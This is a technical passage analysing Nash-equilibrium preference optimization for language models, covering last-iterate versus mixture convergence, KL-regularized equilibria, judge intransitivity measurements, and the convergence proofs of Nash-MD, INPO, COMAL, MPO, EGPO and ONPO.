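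The rival must not depend on the draw. A competitor's existing model and the starting model both meet this condition, but a rival trained against the released checkpoint does not. Even for a fixed rival, the claim holds only on average over draws. For example, suppose three checkpoints always answer a, b and c respectively, and a rival that always answers b beats them 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The rival's expected win rate is 50%, but if the developer releases the checkpoint that always answers a, the rival wins 90% of the time.

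The worst-case claim is about the best rival, and the best rival differs from checkpoint to checkpoint. For the mixture, the rival has to be good against all of the checkpoints at once. For a single released checkpoint, the rival only has to be good against that one. Since different rivals can be best in different rounds,

max over π of (average over t of P(π beats π_t)) ≤ average over t of (max over π of P(π beats π_t)).

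The best rival's win rate against the mixture is at most the average, over checkpoints, of the win rate that each one's best rival achieves against it. The theorem puts an upper limit on the win rate against the mixture, but this inequality does not limit the average from above.

In the example with three fixed answers, the checkpoints' worst-case win rates are 10%, 10% and 20%, an average of 13.3%. Their uniform mixture wins at least 46.7% of the time against any rival.

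This protection depends on drawing a new checkpoint for every response. If a developer draws once and serves that checkpoint to everyone, the checkpoint is fixed before the first comparison, so anyone who tries the model a few times can find out which answer it gives and choose a reply that beats it.

### Why picking the best checkpoint does not help

Developers usually choose a checkpoint by its validation score rather than at random. The checkpoint that does best against one fixed rival does at least as well against that rival as the mixture, because the mixture's win rate is the average of the checkpoints' win rates. But that checkpoint may not inherit the mixture's worst-case guarantee, since it may do badly against another rival, and there may be no checkpoint that matches the mixture against all of them.

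For example, in the 35-round run above, a developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest win rate against the starting model would choose π₁₀, which wins 56.3% of the time. Its exploitability is 13.5 points, hardly better than the starting model's 14.0. A rival that always gives answer a beats it 63.5% of the time.

Comparing the checkpoints with one another does not solve the problem either. Of the three fixed answers, "always c" has the highest average win rate against the other two, at 55%, even though it loses to "always a" 80% of the time. Its 90% win rate against "always b" raises the average.

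Even if exact worst-case win rates were used to choose a single iterate, the best choice in this run would be π₇, whose exploitability of 7.1 points is five times that of the mixture.

The run starts at a KL divergence of 0.122 from the Nash policy, and the divergence proof shows that no exact update reduces it. In this game, every policy at least that far away has an exploitability of 5.8 points or more, so no checkpoint from this starting point can do better, however long the run and whatever the step size. The mixture's exploitability, by contrast, tends to zero as the number of rounds grows and the step size shrinks to match.

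## When is the last iterate as good as the average?

The three-response game is a hard case for the last iterate because it has strong preference cycles. If one response is clearly better than the rest, the same exact updates move the policy towards it. The mixture is then usually worse than the last iterate, because it still contains the early iterates. How much a developer loses by releasing the last iterate therefore depends on how common and how strong preference cycles are.

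### Preferences that come from scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response y a score r(y) and sets

P(y beats y') = 1/(1 + exp(r(y') − r(y))).

Only the difference in scores matters. A response that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time.

Let y* be the response with the highest score. A higher score means a higher win rate against every opponent, so y* does better against π_t than any other response y does. In the update rule Z_t cancels when we compare two responses, which leaves

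change in log(π_t(y*)/π_t(y)) = η × (P(y* beats π_t) − P(y beats π_t)).

With finitely many responses, the right side never falls below some fixed positive amount. The ratio therefore grows exponentially for any step size, and the last iterate converges to "always y*", which is the Nash policy.

Changing how often c beats a turns the three-response game into a Bradley-Terry game. Response b still beats a 90% of the time and c still beats b 90% of the time, so the odds are 9 to 1 in each case. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these odds multiply, so c must beat a with odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time instead of 20%. The table compares the earlier 35-round run with a run in this game that has the same start and step size.

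| Policy | Exploitability with the cycle | Exploitability under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 14.0 points | 29.8 points |
| π₁₀ | 13.5 points | 2.2 points |
| π₂₀ | 14.4 points | 0.04 points |
| π₃₅ | 22.5 points | 0.0001 points |
| Mixture of π₁ to π₃₅ | 1.4 points | 3.9 points |

In the Bradley-Terry game, the mixture still gives b a probability of 7.7%, nearly all of it from the first ten or so policies. More training shrinks these policies' share of the mixture but never to zero, so the mixture's exploitability falls only in proportion to 1/T.

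### A Condorcet winner without scores

A Condorcet winner can exist even if no set of scores explains the preferences. Suppose y* beats every other response at least 1/2 + Δ of the time. It ties with itself, so its win rate against the current policy is at least 1/2 + Δ(1 − π_t(y*)). The update rule and the earlier bound log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8 then give

log π_{t+1}(y*) − log π_t(y*) ≥ ηΔ(1 − π_t(y*)) − η²/8.

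The right side is positive as long as the other responses have a total probability above η/(8Δ). With Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, this threshold is 12.5%, so the bound guarantees that the probability of y* grows until it reaches 87.5%. At that point, the policy's exploitability is at most 6.25 percentage points, since no rival can gain more than half the probability outside y*.

The bound depends heavily on the starting model's probability of y*. If that probability is one third, the bound guarantees a probability of 80% after about 330 rounds. If it is e^−200, as it might be for a 200-token response, the bound guarantees 80% only after about 23,000 rounds.

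The apparent stop at 87.5% comes from the proof and not from the algorithm. The term η²/8 allows for win rates that are spread as widely as possible, but they vary little once y* has most of the probability. Their average squared distance from 1/2 is at most 5/16 of the probability outside y*. For η ≤ 1, this tightens the bound to

log π_{t+1}(y*) − log π_t(y*) ≥ η(Δ − η/5)(1 − π_t(y*)).

If η is less than 5Δ, the probability of y* therefore rises in every round and tends to 1. The last iterate gives y* at least as much probability as the mixture does, however strongly the other responses cycle among themselves.

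Larger steps can reverse the gain. Suppose the original game also had a fourth response, d, that beat a, b and c 51% of the time each. This would make d the Condorcet winner. When b and c each have nearly half the probability, c wins about 70% of the time and d about 51%, so an update with η = 1 reduces d's probability by about 1%. With η below 0.05, d's probability would increase.

### The faster rate for SPO

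Swamy and colleagues' faster rate for the mixture (Corollary 2.5) requires a Condorcet winner with margin Δ and margins of at most Δ between the other policies. Their Δ is twice the one used here because their payoff scale differs. Under this condition, the winner is the best reply to every opponent, as in the Bradley-Terry case. The condition excludes the game with d, where the losing responses beat each other by far more than d beats them. It also excludes some Bradley-Terry games, such as one in which the best response beats the second 60% of the time and the second beats the third 90% of the time.

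For n policies, the detailed version of the corollary bounds the mixture's error by (1 + 2n log T)/(ΔT). The corresponding bound on exploitability is a quarter of that. With three responses, one of which is preferred to each of the others 60% of the time, this bound becomes smaller than the general bound only after nearly 9,000 rounds. For a language model, n would be the number of possible responses, so the bound is of little practical use.

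The proof contains a stronger result than the corollary. It gives an upper bound on the probability of each losing policy in every round, for a uniform starting policy, and this bound shrinks exponentially. The last iterate therefore converges too, and faster than the average, for which Swamy and colleagues state their theorem.

Preferences can also be nearly transitive. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, measure how far a table of pairwise preferences is from one that could be computed from a separate score for each of the two responses. If the table contains log-odds, this distance is zero under Bradley-Terry. They prove that, in the game with a KL penalty, a mirror descent algorithm converges exponentially to the penalized equilibrium at a rate that depends on the distance. When the distance is small, the first step of a related iteration nearly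 reproduces the RLHF solution, and the second includes most of the correction for non-transitive preferences. The fast rate requires a step size based on the distance, and the distance is hard to compute for a large set of responses.

### How often theory predicts cycles

Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and the share of raters who hold each ranking determines whether the majority preferences form a cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility*, Liu and colleagues sampled these shares at random and found cycles in about 6% of cases. This is only a rough reference point, because real populations are unlikely to resemble random shares.

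Their theorem on Condorcet winners assumes random rankings from the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and raters build their rankings from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. Under the same assumptions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly, and with three raters it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

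These theorems seem to have limited relevance to Nash training. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen rater prefers response i to response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), where λ_i and λ_j are the responses' weights. This is a Bradley-Terry model with scores log λ, so the population's preferences have no cycles. The cycles in the theorems arise because a fixed panel of raters is a small sample, and they matter if P is the vote share within that panel. A preference model trained on votes from many raters is meant to estimate the population's probabilities, which under the Luce model would have a Condorcet winner whenever a single response has the largest weight.

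When there is a Condorcet winner, cycles among the other responses don't change the Nash policy, as in the earlier four-response example. More generally, Liu and colleagues show that when there are no ties, any Nash policy gives positive probability only to responses in the top group, the smallest set whose members all beat every response outside it. If this group has three members, the Nash policy gives all three positive probability.

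### What the measurements show

There seem to be no measured cycle rates for people comparing language model responses, and measuring them would take many votes. Detecting a cycle requires enough votes on each of three pairs to establish a majority. About 35 votes per pair can distinguish a two-to-one majority from a tie, but a 51% majority takes nearly 10,000. Preference datasets usually have only a few votes per pair.

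Machine judges are easier to test. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare the outputs of three models on each instruction in the AlpacaEval benchmark. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates were between 21% and 23% for every set of models, close to the 25% expected if a coin flip decided each comparison.

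Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. This result is reassuring for leaderboards, but the Nash policy depends on preferences for individual prompts.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a lower intransitivity rate, 2.0% for GPT-4o's labels on the Nectar dataset. In its separate comparison of judges, GPT-4o was also less intransitive than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In both this study and that of Xu and colleagues, judges were more intransitive when they reasoned step by step before choosing. Stronger judges were less intransitive in both studies, so the rates for current frontier models may be lower.

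Newer models still have this problem. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between items in four sets of 50, judging which joke was funnier, whom to sacrifice to a runaway car, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. They tested every pair in both orders and with four wordings. They then checked for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if i beats j and j beats k, i must beat k by at least the larger of the two margins. All the models violated this rule by more than sampling noise could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

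A violation of strong stochastic transitivity need not be a cycle, so this result does not give a cycle rate. If i beats j 70% of the time, j beats k 70% and i beats k 60%, i is still the Condorcet winner. A violation can also be statistically significant but small. The mixture model that Chawla and colleagues fitted needed only one ranking for eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. They also found cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

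### Disagreement, noise and bias

If a preference cycle reflects real disagreement among raters and the aim is to represent them all, the Nash policy should be mixed, and the last iterate's failure to converge is a serious drawback.

If a judge reverses each verdict at random with the same probability below 1/2, every preference moves closer to 50% but stays on the same side of it. These errors create apparent cycles when the judge sees each pair only once, but they add none to P itself. Position bias is harder to remove. Averaging the two orders cancels a constant preference for the first response, but tiny quirks can still decide the result when little else separates the responses. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, position affected at least one comparison on over 96% of instructions. Showing both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity by 17% to 44% compared with random ordering.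 Some cycles remained even on instructions where all its verdicts were the same in both orders.

These remaining cycles are part of the judge's P, so they will affect training whether or not people share them. *ELSPR* (2025) treats non-transitive preferences as a flaw to remove from a judge's training data. A judge without cycles would have a Condorcet winner on every prompt, barring ties, and the last iterate could converge to it. Chawla and colleagues instead suggest that one model may contain several coherent rankings, so its cycles would arise the same way a population's do. If so, removing the cycles could discard real differences of opinion.

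### Whether the cycles matter

The argument for ignoring cycles is that few prompts have them. The best rival can choose its answer to each prompt separately, so exploitability is an average over prompts. Suppose 8.5% of prompts had a cycle as strong as the one in the three-response game, and the last iterate was as exploitable as π₃₅ on those prompts and a Nash policy on the rest. Its overall exploitability would be only 1.9 points.

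However, the measured rates are for three responses per prompt. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so even a 2% rate would produce an average of 2.4 cycles per prompt. Many of these cycles would contain only responses that lose to a Condorcet winner, and would do no harm. But the rate was highest for models of similar quality, and a policy late in training probably produces many responses of similar quality.

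Cycling also does less harm when the contests are close. If three responses form a circle in which each beats the next 53% of the time, and all three tie with or beat everything else, a policy that always gives one of them has an exploitability of only 3 points. With η = 1, exact updates that start near the Nash policy would take about 360 rounds to complete one circuit, compared with about 35 for the strong cycle in the three-response game. The usual training run is far shorter than 360 rounds.

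The percentage of non-transitive prompts counts both kinds of cycle equally. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their measure and add a second measure that reflects the size of each inconsistency. It was 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the weaker judge's preferences were also further from transitive. Cycles are probably a minor source of error for a developer who trains against a strong judge for a few rounds. They matter more with a weak judge or a long run, especially on open-ended prompts where no answer clearly beats the rest.

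## Does a regularized equilibrium keep the 50% guarantee?

One remedy for cycling is to penalize both players for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model that training starts from. With small enough steps, the last iterate then converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, but the worst-case win rate of that policy is usually below 50%.

### The penalized game

Let π_ref be the reference policy. The first player's payoff is now

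J_τ(π, π') = P(π beats π') − τKL(π‖π_ref) + τKL(π'‖π_ref),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Each player loses τ for every nat (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) between its policy and the reference. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the preference model may be more accurate on responses like those the reference produces, and the reference may be known to be safe.

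Every policy still scores 1/2 against itself, and Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, called π_τ here. It is the best reply to itself, which gives

π_τ(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(P(y beats π_τ)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as it is under the reference.

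### Nash-MD

The algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose for this game, Nash-MD, has two steps per round. It first forms a geometric mixture m_t of the current policy and the reference, by multiplying powers of their probabilities and renormalizing:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ).

It then takes a multiplicative weights step that starts from m_t and also uses m_t as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) × exp(η × P(y beats m_t)).

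A geometric mixture differs from the mixture policy in the earlier theorems. It requires only the current model and the reference, not stored copies of old iterates.

For example, π₁₀ in the earlier 35-round run gives response b a probability of 15.1%, compared with 50% under the starting policy. With the starting policy as the reference, τ = 0.1 and η = 1, the geometric mixture raises b to 17.5%. The second step then lowers it to 14.8%, whereas plain multiplicative weights would lower it to about 12.5%.

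The convergence theorem covers the tabular case, in which the algorithm stores a probability for every response and updates it exactly. With step sizes η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), the last iterate satisfies

KL(π_τ‖π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

### Why the last iterate converges

The proof follows the KL divergence from π_τ to the current policy. Mixing in the reference gives

KL(π_τ‖m_t) ≤ (1 − ητ)KL(π_τ‖π_t) + ητ(KL(π_τ‖π_ref) − KL(m_t‖π_ref)).

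The second step is an ordinary multiplicative weights update, so the earlier bound on log Z_t applies:

KL(π_τ‖π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π_τ‖m_t) + η(1/2 − P(π_τ beats m_t)) + η²/8.

When we combine the two lines, the win rate and the penalties add up to η(1/2 − J_τ(π_τ, m_t)). This is at most zero, because π_τ is the equilibrium. What remains is

KL(π_τ‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ)KL(π_τ‖π_t) + η²/8.

Without a penalty, the factor multiplying the remaining distance is 1, so nothing offsets the drift term η²/8. With a penalty, each round removes a share ητ of that distance. At a constant step size, the bound levels off at η/(8τ), which is why the theorem uses shrinking steps. Replacing Munos and colleagues' 2η² with η²/8 improves the constant in their theorem from 8 to 1/2.

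Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, prove a similar result for INPO. Its update also starts from m_t, but the opponent is the current policy π_t. With the same step sizes, their bound is

KL(π_τ‖π_T) ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T+1)).

C is the larger of 1 and Bτ, where B is an assumed limit on how far any response's log-probability moves from its value under the reference. If the updates are exact and start from the reference, it never moves by more than 1/τ. C is then 1 for any τ up to 1, and the assumption matters only for learned policies.

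The COMAL paper shows that the same update converges exponentially fast with a constant step size η of at most τ/(τ² + 0.5). At the largest step this allows, the bound on the distance to π_τ halves about every 70 rounds for τ = 0.1 and every 6,900 for τ = 0.01. Some larger steps may also work. In the three-response game with τ = 0.01, a linear approximation shows that the policy spirals towards π_τ if η is below about 0.46 and away from it if η is larger.

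### How close real runs get

By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence from π_τ to the last iterate is D, their win rates against any given rival differ by at most √(D/2). Under Nash-MD's bound with the improved constant, this difference is at most 5 percentage points after about 100/τ² rounds. That is 10,000 rounds for τ = 0.1 and about 1.6 million for τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their language model experiments. A weaker penalty (smaller τ) moves the equilibrium closer to a Nash policy but increases the number of rounds the bound requires.

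Those experiments ran for 10,000 steps, and the practical algorithm differs from the theoretical one in several ways. It takes a single gradient step instead of solving a full optimization problem. It also mixes the current and reference models one token at a time, which does not give the same distribution as mixing whole responses. The theorem's schedule reduces the reference's weight in the mixture to 12.5% by round 14 and keeps reducing it, whereas the experiments used a fixed weight, tuned separately from τ.

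INPO returns the policy from the final round, and Zhang and colleagues justify this with their last-iterate theorem. Their experiments ran for three rounds with τ of about 0.0017. With these values, the theorem's upper bound on the policy's distance to π_τ is over two million nats. The distance from π_τ to the reference is at most 1/(2τ), or about 300 nats, because π_τ cannot win more than 100% of comparisons with the reference. The theorem therefore supports returning the last iterate of a very long run, but gives little reason to think that the policy after three rounds is close to π_τ.

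### What the equilibrium guarantees

Suppose that training does reach π_τ. Because it is the equilibrium, J_τ(π_τ, π') is at least 1/2 for every rival π'. Moving the penalties to the other side gives

P(π_τ beats π') ≥ 1/2 + τKL(π_τ‖π_ref) − τKL(π'‖π_ref).

The 50% guarantee therefore holds against every rival policy whose KL divergence from the reference is no larger than that of π_τ. Above that level, the guaranteed win rate falls by τ for every additional nat. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit by claiming a win rate of at least one half only "if the KL divergence terms are negligible".

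The formula for π_τ also gives the exact win rate:

P(π_τ beats π') = 1/2 + τKL(π_τ‖π_ref) − τKL(π'‖π_ref) + τKL(π'‖π_τ).

The guarantee leaves out the last term, which is large for rivals that differ a lot from π_τ. A rival therefore can't beat π_τ just by moving far from the reference. It has to move in roughly the same direction as π_τ did, and go further. Among fixed answers, the best rival is always the response whose probability π_τ increases by the largest factor relative to the reference.

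A rival policy can be at most K nats from the reference, where K is minus the logarithm of the reference's smallest probability. The exploitability of π_τ is therefore at most τK. As τ approaches zero, this bound also approaches zero, and π_τ approaches a Nash policy, or the one closest to the reference if there are several.

However, weakening the penalty does not extend the 50% guarantee to rivals arbitrarily far from the reference. π_τ is never further from the reference than a Nash policy, because otherwise the inequality would imply that π_τ beats the Nash policy more than half the time, which no policy can do. The main benefit of a small τ is that the guarantee weakens more slowly as rivals move further from the reference than π_τ.

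### The equilibrium in the three-response game

The table takes the earlier starting point as the reference and solves the equation for π_τ at three strengths of the penalty.

| Policy | Probabilities of a, b, c | KL divergence from the reference | Against a | Against b | Against c | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20.0%, 50.0%, 30.0% | 0 | 61.0% | 54.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
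| π_τ, τ = 1 | 18.5%, 47.1%, 34.4% | 0.005 | 58.5% | 56.4% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| π_τ, τ = 0.1 | 27.5%, 28.0%, 44.5% | 0.101 | 47.8% | 56.8% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| π_τ, τ = 0.01 | 35.6%, 27.0%, 37.4% | 0.122 | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.9% | 49.5% |
| Nash policy | 36.4%, 27.3%, 36.4% | 0.122 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

At τ = 1 the equilibrium stays very close to the reference policy. It wins 50.9% of comparisons with the reference, which satisfies the guarantee, but a policy that always answers c beats it 63.3% of the time. At τ = 0.1 the equilibrium's exploitability is 2.9 points, well below the limit τK of 16 points.

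In the Bradley-Terry version of the game, where plain multiplicative weights already converge, the penalty only increases exploitability. With τ = 0.1 and the same reference, π_τ outputs c about 97% of the time and has an exploitability of 1.4 points.

### Which rivals matter

The restricted guarantee covers many of the rivals a developer can easily build. For example, a rival might sample eight responses from the reference model and return the best one. It never returns any response more than eight times as often as the reference does, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most log 8, or 2.1 nats. With τ = 0.008, π_τ wins against it at least 48.3% of the time. If the rival picks from 1,000 samples, π_τ is still guaranteed to win at least 44.5% of the time.

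The preference model tends to be less reliable on responses from rivals farther from the reference policy, and a policy trained to satisfy it may exploit its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to stay close to the reference. When they removed the penalty from INPO, its win rate fell from 42.6% to 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 37.8% to 36.5% on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that compare a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The differences are small, and neither benchmark tests the model against its strongest rival, so the results are weak evidence that the penalty helps and provide little information about worst-case win rates.

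By contrast, Liu and colleagues hold that the penalized equilibrium loses robust alignment (the 50% guarantee against any competitor), and they classify both Nash-MD and INPO as lacking it. A competitor's model incurs no penalty for being far from someone else's reference policy. With τ = 0.008, the guaranteed win rate falls to zero once a competitor is 62.5 nats further from the reference policy than π_τ is. For 500-token responses, that is an average of an eighth of a nat per token, and a model from another developer could easily differ by more.

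The regularized equilibrium π_τ can also lose almost every comparison. Suppose one response beats every other response 100% of the time, but the reference policy gives it a probability of e^−200. With τ = 0.008, the equilibrium can raise that probability by a factor of at most e^125, to e^−75. In practice, π_τ would never give the winning response, and its win rate against that response would be close to zero. With INPO's smaller τ, π_τ is guaranteed a win rate of about 17% against the same response.

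Liu and colleagues are right about the claim as usually stated, because π_τ does not win at least half the time against "any competing policy". How much this matters depends on whether the judge's preferences can be trusted far from the reference policy. If they can, the penalty removes a meaningful guarantee. If they can't, a Nash policy's 50% win rate against distant rivals may not hold with human raters either, so less is lost by restricting the guarantee than it seems.

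Nan and colleagues still measure regret in the penalized game, so an algorithm can have no regret by their measure and still lose well over half its comparisons with a rival far from the reference policy. Developers who want the 50% guarantee can keep the penalty to stabilize training and update the reference policy along the way, as COMAL does.

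## Can the final checkpoint be proved to reach the original equilibrium?

The final checkpoint can be proved to reach the original equilibrium when updates are exact and the game has a limited number of responses. Two families of methods have such proofs, and both keep the 50% guarantee. One solves a penalized game, makes the solution the new reference policy and repeats. The other computes each update against a prediction of the next opponent. None of these proofs shows that a neural network learning from sampled comparisons reaches the original Nash policy.

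### Changing the opponent in the update

Multiplicative weights scores each response against the current policy. Suppose the update scores it against some other opponent μ instead:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × P(y beats μ)).

If the Nash policy π* gives every response positive probability, it ties with μ, as it does with every policy. The earlier divergence calculation then gives

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π*‖π_t) = log E exp(η × (P(y beats μ) − 1/2)),

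where E is the average over responses y drawn from π_t. If μ is π_t, the exponent averages zero and the divergence cannot fall. If μ beats π_t, the exponent has a negative average, so the divergence can fall.

A plain step from π_t produces a policy that beats π_t. A look-ahead method uses this policy only as a provisional opponent. It goes back to π_t and takes the real step against that opponent.

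Let V be the variance in win rate against π_t among responses y drawn from π_t. For small η, the plain step raises the divergence by about η²V/2. The provisional policy beats π_t by about ηV, which contributes −η²V to the change in divergence under the look-ahead step, so this step lowers the divergence by about η²V/2.

The three-response game shows this almost exactly. The earlier plain step with η = 1 went from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.178, 0.478, 0.343) and raised the divergence from 0.122 to 0.127. Against this new policy, the three responses win 41.2%, 43.4% and 63.8% of the time. The look-ahead step applies these win rates to the starting policy and reaches (0.184, 0.470, 0.346), which lowers the divergence to 0.117. The two resulting policies differ by less than one percentage point in each probability, but plain steps spiral away from the equilibrium while look-ahead steps spiral towards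 it.

### Moving the reference policy

COMAL goes further and uses the next policy itself as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(P(y beats π_{t+1})/τ).

This is the formula for the regularized equilibrium, with π_t as the reference policy. Because π_{t+1} appears on both sides, each outer round needs an inner algorithm to solve the penalized game. Liu and colleagues use INPO for this in their experiments. They then make the solution the new reference policy and start again.

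The proof that KL to the Nash policy never rises takes only a few lines. Take the logarithm of the update and average it over the responses of π*, then average it over the responses of π_{t+1}. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the normalizing constant and leaves

KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) = KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) + (P(π* beats π_{t+1}) − 1/2)/τ.

Neither term on the right can be negative, because a divergence is at least zero and a Nash policy never loses more than half the time. The result holds for any τ, so a developer can change the penalty's strength between rounds and need not reduce it to zero.

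With τ = 0.1, exact solutions in the three-response game are as follows.

| Outer rounds | Probabilities of a, b, c | KL divergence from the Nash policy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0%, 50.0%, 30.0% | 0.122 | 14.0 points |
| 1 | 27.5%, 28.0%, 44.5% | 0.021 | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 35.9%, 23.9%, 40.2% | 0.004 | 2.5 points |
| 3 | 38.0%, 25.8%, 36.2% | 0.001 | 0.7 points |

The first row after the start is the regularized equilibrium from the previous section's table. INPO with a fixed reference would stay there, but each further round of COMAL removes about 80% of the remaining divergence.

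To show that the process ends at a Nash policy, Liu and colleagues add up the equation over all rounds. The divergences KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) sum to at most KL(π*‖π₁), so the steps shrink to zero. Any limit is therefore a policy that the update leaves unchanged. If that policy gives every response positive probability, all responses have the same win rate against it. This win rate must be 50%, so the policy is a Nash policy.

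The condition on positive probabilities matters because the update also leaves "always a" unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that some Nash policy gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the starting model. Since the divergence from this policy never rises, none of those responses' probabilities can approach zero.

### What COMAL and MPO leave open

The theorem for COMAL establishes that the last iterate converges to a Nash policy as the number of outer rounds grows, but it gives no rate. The exponential rate in the same paper applies to the inner algorithm and the penalized game. Liu and colleagues use that rate to derive a finite bound for the original game. By setting τ in proportion to ε, they obtain an error of ε in on the order of 1/ε² updates. That bound comes from solving one game with a weak penalty, so it does not depend on moving the reference policy.

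A second theorem allows approximate inner solutions. In outer round t, the divergence from the exact solution to the computed one must be at most c²/(9t⁴), where c depends on the game and the starting model. In the three-response game, this limit is about 10⁻²⁴ in the first round. At τ = 0.1, the inner algorithm's bound guarantees this accuracy after about 5,300 updates. The language-model runs moved the reference after six updates, so the theorem does not cover them, although its condition is probably far stricter than necessary.

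*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two-level scheme and calls the reference policy a magnet because each update pulls the current policy towards it. Within one penalized game, the bound on the divergence is multiplied by 1/(1 + ητ) at each update. The abstract's "linear convergence rate" refers to this inner process, in which the error falls exponentially. For the original game, the theorem is again asymptotic. The divergence to the nearest Nash policy strictly decreases in every outer round until the policy is a Nash policy.

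Other papers report MPO's result differently. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* lists MPO's convergence to the original equilibrium as asymptotic, but a later comparison by some of the same researchers gives a rate of order 1/ε². That is the rate a single game with a weak penalty would give, as in the COMAL paper. Liu and colleagues state that MPO's theory requires exact inner solutions, but Wang and colleagues refer to an extension for approximate ones.

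In practice, neither method provides a way to tell when the inner game has been solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and move the magnet after a preset number of updates.

### Predicting the next opponent

Look-ahead methods do without the inner loop. EGPO combines the look-ahead step with a fixed reference policy:

π_{t+1/2}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ) × exp(η × P(y beats π_t)),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ) × exp(η × P(y beats π_{t+1/2})).

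With exact win rates, the last iterate converges to the regularized equilibrium π_τ, and the error shrinks in proportion to (1 − ητ)^T. The paper also lists a rate of order 1/ε rounds, up to logarithmic factors, for reaching exploitability ε in the original game. Both claims can hold if τ is chosen based on ε, because the exploitability of π_τ is at most τK and a small enough τ brings it below ε. A run with a fixed positive τ still converges to π_τ, so a smaller ε requires a new run with a smaller τ.

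When K is large, this can take many rounds. If K is 200, the bound guarantees an exploitability of at most 5 points only for τ up to 0.00025. With τ at 0.00025, the factor (1 − ητ)^T takes 4,000 rounds to fall to about 37%, even if η = 1.

Optimistic multiplicative weights uses no penalty and no provisional policy. It predicts the next win rates by assuming that the latest change will repeat:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × [2P(y beats π_t) − P(y beats π_{t−1})]).

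The plain step would have only P(y beats π_t) in the brackets. The extra term, P(y beats π_t) − P(y beats π_{t−1}), reduces the push towards a response whose advantage is disappearing. In a cycle, this reduction comes before the policy overshoots.

In a linear approximation near the Nash policy of the three-response game, with η = 1, the KL divergence falls by about 4% per round with the look-ahead step and about 5% with the optimistic step, but rises by about 4% with the plain step.

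### ONPO's last-iterate claim

Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO) applies this update to language models, and its two versions make different claims. In the first version, *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proves a rate of order 1/T for the mixture, which improves on the order 1/√T of plain self-play. It proves nothing about the last iterate, which is the policy the algorithm returns.

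The published NeurIPS 2025 version adds the missing theorem on last-iterate convergence. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the Nash policy is unique and η is at most 1/8, the divergence from the Nash policy to the last iterate falls exponentially. Tables in other papers that list only average-iterate convergence for ONPO are consistent with the earlier version.

The proof of the new theorem refers to a 2020 result by Wei and others for general zero-sum games, and the theorem states only that the base of the exponential is a constant above 1. That constant can be extremely close to 1. In the three-response game with η = 1/8, for example, the divergence near the Nash policy halves about every 1,000 rounds.

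The theorem about the mixture also seems to contain an error. Both versions bound the duality gap after T rounds by 4√D/T, where D is the largest divergence of any policy from the starting model and η is the smaller of 1/2 and √D. Suppose there are two responses, the judge always prefers the first, and the starting model gives it a probability of e^−200. Then D is 200 and η is 1/2. Each round adds 1/4 to the first response's log-odds, so after 400 rounds its probability is still only about e^−100. The mixture therefore loses almost every comparison with the first response, and its duality gap is nearly 1, while the stated bound is 0.14.

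Replacing √D with D appears to fix the problem, since the standard argument gives a bound of 4D/T for η = 1/2, which is still of order 1/T. With D = 200, the corrected bound guarantees that the mixture's exploitability is at most 5 points after 8,000 rounds, compared with 40,000 rounds for plain self-play.

### A faster rate for optimistic updates

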